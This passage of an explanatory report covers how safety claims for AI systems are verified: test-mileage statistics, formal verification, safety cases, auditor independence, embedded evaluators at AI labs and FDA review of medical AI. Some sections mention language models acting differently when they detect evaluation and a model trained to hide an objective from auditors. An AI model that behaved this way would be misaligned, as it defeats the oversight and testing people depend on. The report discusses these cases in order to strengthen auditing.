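The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because a single death during the test raises the figure to about 435 million. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving, because the test has to distinguish two similar death rates. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, the cars would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion.

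Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero, since the earlier miles describe the old version. A company that updates its cars every month would therefore never finish a 102-day test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

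Old evidence may be worth less than it appears, even when little has changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car tested in winter and then used in the same city in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. With an assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

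### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot show that a system meets this standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

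Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no other information should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of complete ignorance,

Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of a billion is one in a million.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In tests of one command-and-control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

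Airliners have the safety record to justify their certification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that aviation engineers examine how the software works and why it should contain few or no faults, and use testing to support that reasoning. They consider such an examination infeasible for a neural network, because its inner workings are largely opaque.

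Testing is still useful for AI. A hospital can have its doctors check 6,000 notes to test a claim of 1 error in 2,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea, attributed to them by others, that one numerical limit applies to all software. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for.

### Starting from earlier evidence

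Conservative Bayesian inference combines road tests with earlier evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, imagine an assessor who is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because of simulations and checks of the car's simple emergency systems. The assessor has no firm view about the other 10%, so the method makes the least favourable assumption, that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because road tests have the most trouble detecting such a car.

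After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

9 × exp((p − ε)n),

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is a hundredth of it. The 9 represents the initial odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, it takes 476 million.

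The argument is then about the 90%. An assessor who overestimates the emergency systems will accept the car too early, and 69 million miles without a death will do little to reveal the mistake. Under the method's formula, one death also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the least favourable assumption after a death is that a "safe" car would be almost perfect, which makes the death very strong evidence that this car is not safe.

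In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides when a car must intervene. If the monitor's failure log doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers, even a calculation meant to be conservative can give dangerously optimistic results.

A company can also build its proof over time, an approach called bootstrapping. It releases a few copies, claims safety only for the first year, and uses that year's record to support a claim for a larger fleet in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with 95% prior confidence that a system has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could support a first-year claim covering 100,000 hours. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and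 Rushby agree that it needs strong prior evidence and accept that early users face more risk than later ones.

### Simulation, dangerous scenarios and minor crashes

Simulated driving is far cheaper than real driving. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million by 2020. A simulated record without failures shows that the software can handle the pedestrians, rain and brakes in the simulator. If engineers think there is a 5% chance that the simulator misrepresents braking on wet leaves, a billion more simulated runs will not reduce that doubt, but a day spent comparing the simulator with a real car on a test track might.

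Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that faster computers had eased the shortage of test hours, so confidence now depended more on the test equipment and on how each run was judged to have passed. For example, a simulator that counts near misses as successes can give a perfect record to a system that drives badly.

Most simulated miles are uneventful, so engineers use importance sampling, which *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes as concentrating simulation effort in high-risk regions. They run dangerous scenes much more often than these occur on the road and then weight the results:

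estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢfᵢ, with w = (frequency on the road) / (frequency in the test).

Here f is 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car hits the child on 1% of those trips. The true rate is one collision in 10 million trips. If engineers simulate only this scene, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 collisions, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate will be close to the true rate. Ordinary random simulation would need about a billion trips for the same precision.

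The estimate is accurate only if the weight is accurate. If children run out on 1 trip in 20,000, the true risk is five times as high as the estimate, however many simulations the engineers run. The estimate also leaves out dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the questions most likely to do so to the much larger number that users will ask. The method assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which is a strong assumption for a clinical assistant whose use spreads from one department to another.

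Another way to shorten testing is to count less severe events. US drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it matches that rate. For reported injuries, the distance was 3.9 million miles. These distances are practical, but crashes are a good proxy for deaths only if the ratio between them stays the same. Human drivers had about one death for every 174 reported crashes. A self-driving car with half as many crashes would still kill more people if one in 60 of its crashes were fatal. This could happen if the software avoided most car-park scrapes but occasionally, while driving at full speed, failed to brake for a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe.

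### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof. For a neural network f, the proof has the form

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) meets a condition Y.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Researchers compressed a prototype's two-gigabyte table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

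In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks against written requirements. One requirement was that a network must never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Their program proved this for all 42 networks they checked. Another requirement limited the advice a network could give after a weak left turn when the two aircraft were far apart vertically. The program found an input that broke this rule, which random testing could easily have missed.

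Each network has 300 units that each output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the rest is linear arithmetic that standard methods can solve. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, so the program first calculates the range of each unit's value. Suppose inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, one unit computes max(0, 2a − b), and the score is 3 minus that unit's output. Since 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, the unit outputs between 0 and 2, and the score can never fall below 1. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs at once. The program splits the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide to settle it.

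Newer tools, such as α,β-CROWN, answer most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds and can handle image networks with millions of parameters. For images, they usually prove only that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular photograph will not alter the network's answer. Formal verification is also far from routine in newer products such as AI agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found limited use of it in all four engineering fields surveyed, including power systems and autonomous vehicles.

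These tools cannot prove that the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write down a region X that contains every possible image of a pedestrian, in any clothes, posture, light or weather, and no other images. A formula that defined this set would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. A company could prove that small pixel changes do not affect the result for 10,000 photographs of pedestrians. But when a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than the proof allows, so the proof does not cover the new image.

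Even a correct proof covers less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The ACAS Xu proof assumes that the drone's sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. It also shows only that the network will advise a turn, which could still be too late or in the wrong direction.

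### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single method fully supports the claim that a self-driving car is safe, so its maker has to combine several in one argument, called a safety case. The US standard UL 4600, which covers products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test, but it lists many hazards and weaknesses that the safety case has to address.

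Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case as a hierarchy of claims. Evidence supports the lowest claims, and each step of the argument explains why the claims below it justify the one above. They advise relying as little as possible on the learned parts of a system and guarding those parts with runtime monitors. They concede, however, that a monitor may itself need AI if it has to recognise other road users.

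Suppose the maker of a driverless shuttle claims that, on one hospital campus in dry daylight, it will hit a person on at most 1 trip in 100,000. Testing alone would take 300,000 clean trips. The maker has made only 30,000, with the monitor switched off and a safety driver on board, and argues as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software heads for a collision with a person on at most 1 trip in 10,000 | 30,000 trips without such an event | The maker updated the software after 12,000 of the trips |
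| The monitor fails to stop the shuttle in at most 1 such case in 20 | 59 successful stops for a dummy | The dummy was always in plain view |
| The two fail independently, so their rates multiply to 1 in 200,000 | They use different sensors | A parked van can hide a person from both |

The maker's arithmetic is correct, and the result is twice as good as the claim requires, but the counter-arguments change it considerably. The 18,000 trips since the update support a rate no lower than 1 in 6,000. If a van hides the person in a fifth of the dangerous cases and the monitor misses all of those, it misses 24% of dangerous cases (20%, plus 5% of the remaining 80%). The shuttle could then hit someone on 1 trip in 25,000, which is four times the claimed limit.

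The maker can respond by slowing the shuttle to walking pace beside parked vehicles, repeating the monitor tests with hidden dummies and making another 12,000 trips. It could also ban parking along the route, which would remove the hazard more cheaply than better software would. The original case gave the maker no reason to consider any of these measures.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees confirmation bias as a basic weakness of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She wants analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

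The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports this criticism. The aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recently completed safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

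Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes counter-arguments part of the case. Its users record each reason for doubt, called a defeater, and must either answer it or state that some doubt remains. This makes problems harder to ignore, but the shuttle's maker could still fill the third column with objections that are easy to answer. The method is likely to work better if the people who write the objections gain from finding a serious one and do not report to the manager whose launch date depends on the case.

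There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are often wrong, even when done in good faith. In 2011, he and Littlewood complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Regulators could start by keeping every safety case they accept and comparing its claimed failure rate with the rate observed in service.

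## Who verifies: independence, access and conformity assessment

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to launch the product. The shuttle's maker chose the tests, ran them and wrote the objections to its own argument. An outside checker can correct for this only if the maker does not control the check.

### What makes a check independent

A verifier who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements.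 These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone.

The choice of tests matters too, because a maker can avoid its product's weak points without falsifying any result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a hospital using the model in the meantime doesn't know about the fault.

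A checker also needs the right to publish. Under the contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers needed the company's written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay testers and never made payment depend on their results. It said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the approval requirement would also have let it block an unwelcome finding.

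Finally, someone has to be able to act on a bad result. A regulator can refuse approval, whereas a research group that the maker has invited can only report what it found. The usual arrangements differ mainly in who has this power, and when:

| Arrangement | Who decides before sale | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State review | A public authority | FDA review of many US medical devices | The authority relies heavily on the maker's data |
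| Notified body | A private firm that the state has authorised | Most diagnostic software in the EU | The maker chooses and pays the firm |
| Self-certification with recalls | The maker | Cars in the United States | The public bears the risk until someone finds the fault |
| Internal control | Staff of the company itself | Banks' credit models | The staff answer to the same management |

Countries that apply the UN's driving regulations require state approval before sale. To strengthen internal control, US bank supervisors expect "effective challenge" from staff with enough independence and standing to reject a model.

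### The EU AI Act's routes

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. Article 43 sets out several routes.

A model that assesses people's creditworthiness goes through internal control. Its provider checks the quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. No outside body has to examine the model first. High-risk systems for hiring and education follow the same procedure. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body unless they have fully applied recognised standards or specifications.

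Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, AI in a product already covered by certain EU safety laws follows the conformity assessment procedure in those laws. The Act put medical devices in this group, so a notified body assessing a mammogram reader under the device rules would check the AI Act's requirements at the same time. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act's list that already includes cars. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in that part and take effect only through later rules under each product's own law.

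A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. A company that builds a high-risk product on a supplier's language model therefore has to find out whether the next update to that model counts as a substantial modification.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

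Internal control will still have some force because authorities will be able to demand the documentation, and providers that breach their duties can be fined. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banks, the authority will normally be their financial supervisor. But these powers won't help an applicant rejected because of a faulty model until the supervisor examines that model.

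### How outside checks have failed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or had the implants tested, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounted in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

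The court held that a notified body had no general duty to do any of these things, although it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. EU device law now requires unannounced visits at least once every five years and tests of sample products. The equivalent for a clinical AI assistant is to test the version that hospitals use, through an ordinary customer account, because the supplier could prepare a special copy for the auditor.

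Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group then left MCAS out of its training report.

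In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did delegated work, 39% of those who replied perceived potential undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do such work and prohibits interference with them. The case also suggests that a significant design change should reopen the review, even if the maker considers the change minor.

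Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected the tests, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel. In normal driving, the software reduced the emission controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

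Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, but a language model can behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. A hospital can reduce this risk by making test cases look like everyday requests and comparing the error rate in tests with the rate in ordinary use.

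### What a checker has to see

The claims that an auditor can support depend on what the maker lets the auditor examine.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask questions and read the answers | "At most 1% errors on cases like these" | Failures that the questions do not trigger |
| Logs and written reasoning | Read records of earlier runs | "This failure did not appear in last month's records" | Events and motives that the records omit |
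| Model internals | Measure activations, retrain the model | "These safeguards survive attempts to train them away" | Knowledge that current methods cannot find |
| Staff and documents | Question engineers, read internal reports | "The company followed its own safety procedure" | Whatever staff do not know or disclose |

In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Only one team had such limited access, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the limits of testing from outside.

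Internal documents can reveal doubts that a company leaves out of its public claims. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, as well as a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning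 threshold.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work on these terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. The six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, which can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) but cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

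Even without a veto, a company can remove important evidence from a report. The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Readers can learn which kinds of evidence are missing but cannot check whether the evidence justifies this conclusion.

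A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December because the missing information could help competitors, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would meet the objection about competitors, provided the committee could keep it secret.

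Redaction rights need not do this much damage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI chose narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally,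 but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of the September promise.

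Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. These messages matter because staff may discuss a failed test there long before anyone puts it in a report. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

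Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the more basic objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to publish an uncomfortable conclusion about Anthropic counts in its favour, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

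State testers of these models can also depend on developers' invitations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. In a parliamentary answer on 3 December, a minister said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment, but did not say whether that includes every new model (*USA*, UK Parliament, 2026).

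Independent assessment matters to hospitals and banks because they rent these models and cannot examine the internals themselves. One hidden fault in a popular model could affect many of them at once. The embedded assessors mostly study whether models deceive people or evade oversight, and whether the developer would notice. A bank could use these findings when deciding how much to let an agent do unsupervised. The findings don't show how often a hospital's note-drafting product omits a drug, so the hospital has to test that on its own notes. It can also ask the supplier for a fixed model version, notice of changes and a list of what the assessors could not examine.

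An auditor also needs a definite claim to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The maker of a narrow product can write such a claim by filling in the template Pr(F | D) ≤ r, but there is no agreed way to measure r for the claim that a general-purpose model will not undermine human control.

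### Proving which model answered

A customer who rents access to a model over the internet cannot see which model produced an answer. The supplier could have an expensive model audited and then answer customers with a cheaper one at busy times. Cryptographic methods can detect this substitution.

The supplier publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters w, which in practice no other parameters can match. For each input x and answer y, it then produces a mathematical proof that

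some w matches the published code, and running the model with w on x gives y.

The customer can check the proof without learning w, which is why cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof. If an auditor tested the model with the same code, the customer knows that the answer came from the tested model. When a model chooses its words partly at random, the supplier also has to commit to the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the supplier could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked.

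Proving cryptographically that a particular model produced an answer takes far more computation than producing the answer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proof times of up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A doctor cannot wait that long, but a hospital could request proofs for a random sample of last week's answers. Alternatively, a secure chip can sign a record of the program it ran. This takes less computation, but customers must trust the chip's maker.

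The proof does not show that y is correct. If a patient's record gives the wrong body weight, the audited model may calculate a dangerous dose, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also does not protect against a model that behaves better when it detects a test, because the same w produces both kinds of behaviour.

### Secret tests and qualified auditors

A test becomes less useful once its questions enter a model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model answers 80% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions. Its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%, so its error rate will appear to be 14% instead of 20%.

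In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect by writing new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on these than on the original test, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of the effect.

Keeping test questions secret helps if they stay secret. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them and publish only the results. It cites as a precedent Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme for carmakers that has published crash-test ratings since 1997. A tester who sends secret questions to a supplier's computers reveals them to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier to store them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from reading the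 questions and finding mistakes in them.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Accreditation bodies assess whether auditors are competent and impartial, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Such a certificate covers how a company organises its work, so it is not evidence that a particular product rarely fails. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators of advanced models. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

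An approved auditor can still miss a fraud, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP. Organisers of quality schemes for medical laboratories test competence more directly, by sending the laboratories samples whose contents the organisers already know and comparing the results. An accreditor could test AI auditors the same way, by giving them models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues did, and publishing how many faults each auditor found.

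## Independent evidence in medicine

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medical AI product usually tests it and sends the results to the FDA. Independent researchers often get to test the product only after hospitals have started using it, if at all.

### What the FDA reviews before sale

The maker of a high-risk device must supply clinical evidence to get premarket approval. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did in 2018. Most AI products use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, but it does not require a new study of patients.

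AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 (96%) of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 came through the 510(k) pathway. About three-quarters were for radiology. The FDA's public list had grown to 1,614 entries by its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Small losses of accuracy can add up along a chain of predicates. Suppose reviewers accept any new program whose tumour detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. After five such steps, a product could detect 80% of tumours where the first in the chain detected 90%, even though each product passed its comparison. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a device can still serve as a predicate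 after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

The FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the published summaries leave out most of the information in an application. If a summary mentions no clinical study, the FDA's reviewers may still have seen one, but a hospital has nothing to check.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker may need to retrain a program when scanners or patients change, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let makers obtain permission for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and their possible effects. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without another submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA's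 August 2025 guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The update plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). The developers had to keep the test patients separate from the training patients and show that the new version did no worse in subgroups. Because the plan set the targets in advance, the developers could not choose a measure after seeing the results to make the new version look better.

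Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. The researchers who did the count could not identify the barriers. Some makers may sell models that they do not expect to retrain. Use is probably rising, since IntuitionLabs cites a separate count of 30 plans among 295 clearances in 2025.

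Hospitals also need to be told about changes to the software. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% relied at least partly on new labels or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the product's interface. A hospital that does not reread the instructions could blame its patients or staff for a shift in results that the software caused.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025 and put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal year 2026 (FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). In October 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

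### Published studies and recalls

Windecker and colleagues read the public summaries of 903 devices. They found a reported clinical performance study for 505 (56%), an explicit statement that there was no such study for 218, and neither for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised, 41 collected new data without randomising, 193 used existing records and 259 had no stated design. Fewer than a third of the studies had separate results for men and women.

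Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that mainly measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The figure of 34 is probably an undercount, because the researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries. Windecker and colleagues had counted 53 randomised or other prospective studies among fewer devices. A program that measures the size of the heart from a scan may not need an outcome trial, because a doctor can check the measurement. The case for a trial is much stronger when a program selects which scans a second doctor will read.

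Devices without published studies seem to have more recalls, but the link is weaker than it first appears. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, and that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

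*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and some recalls concern faults unrelated to AI. After adjusting for differences between devices, such as whether they included hardware, Ren and colleagues estimated the first-year recall risk of a typical radiology device with hardware at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

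A recall also requires someone to notice the fault. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors to launch early could explain this, but wider use of these companies' products could too. A hospital has good reason to ask a maker for missing test data and should not accept a clean recall record instead.

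### External validation of the Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treatment raise the risk of death. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which had not gone through FDA clearance.

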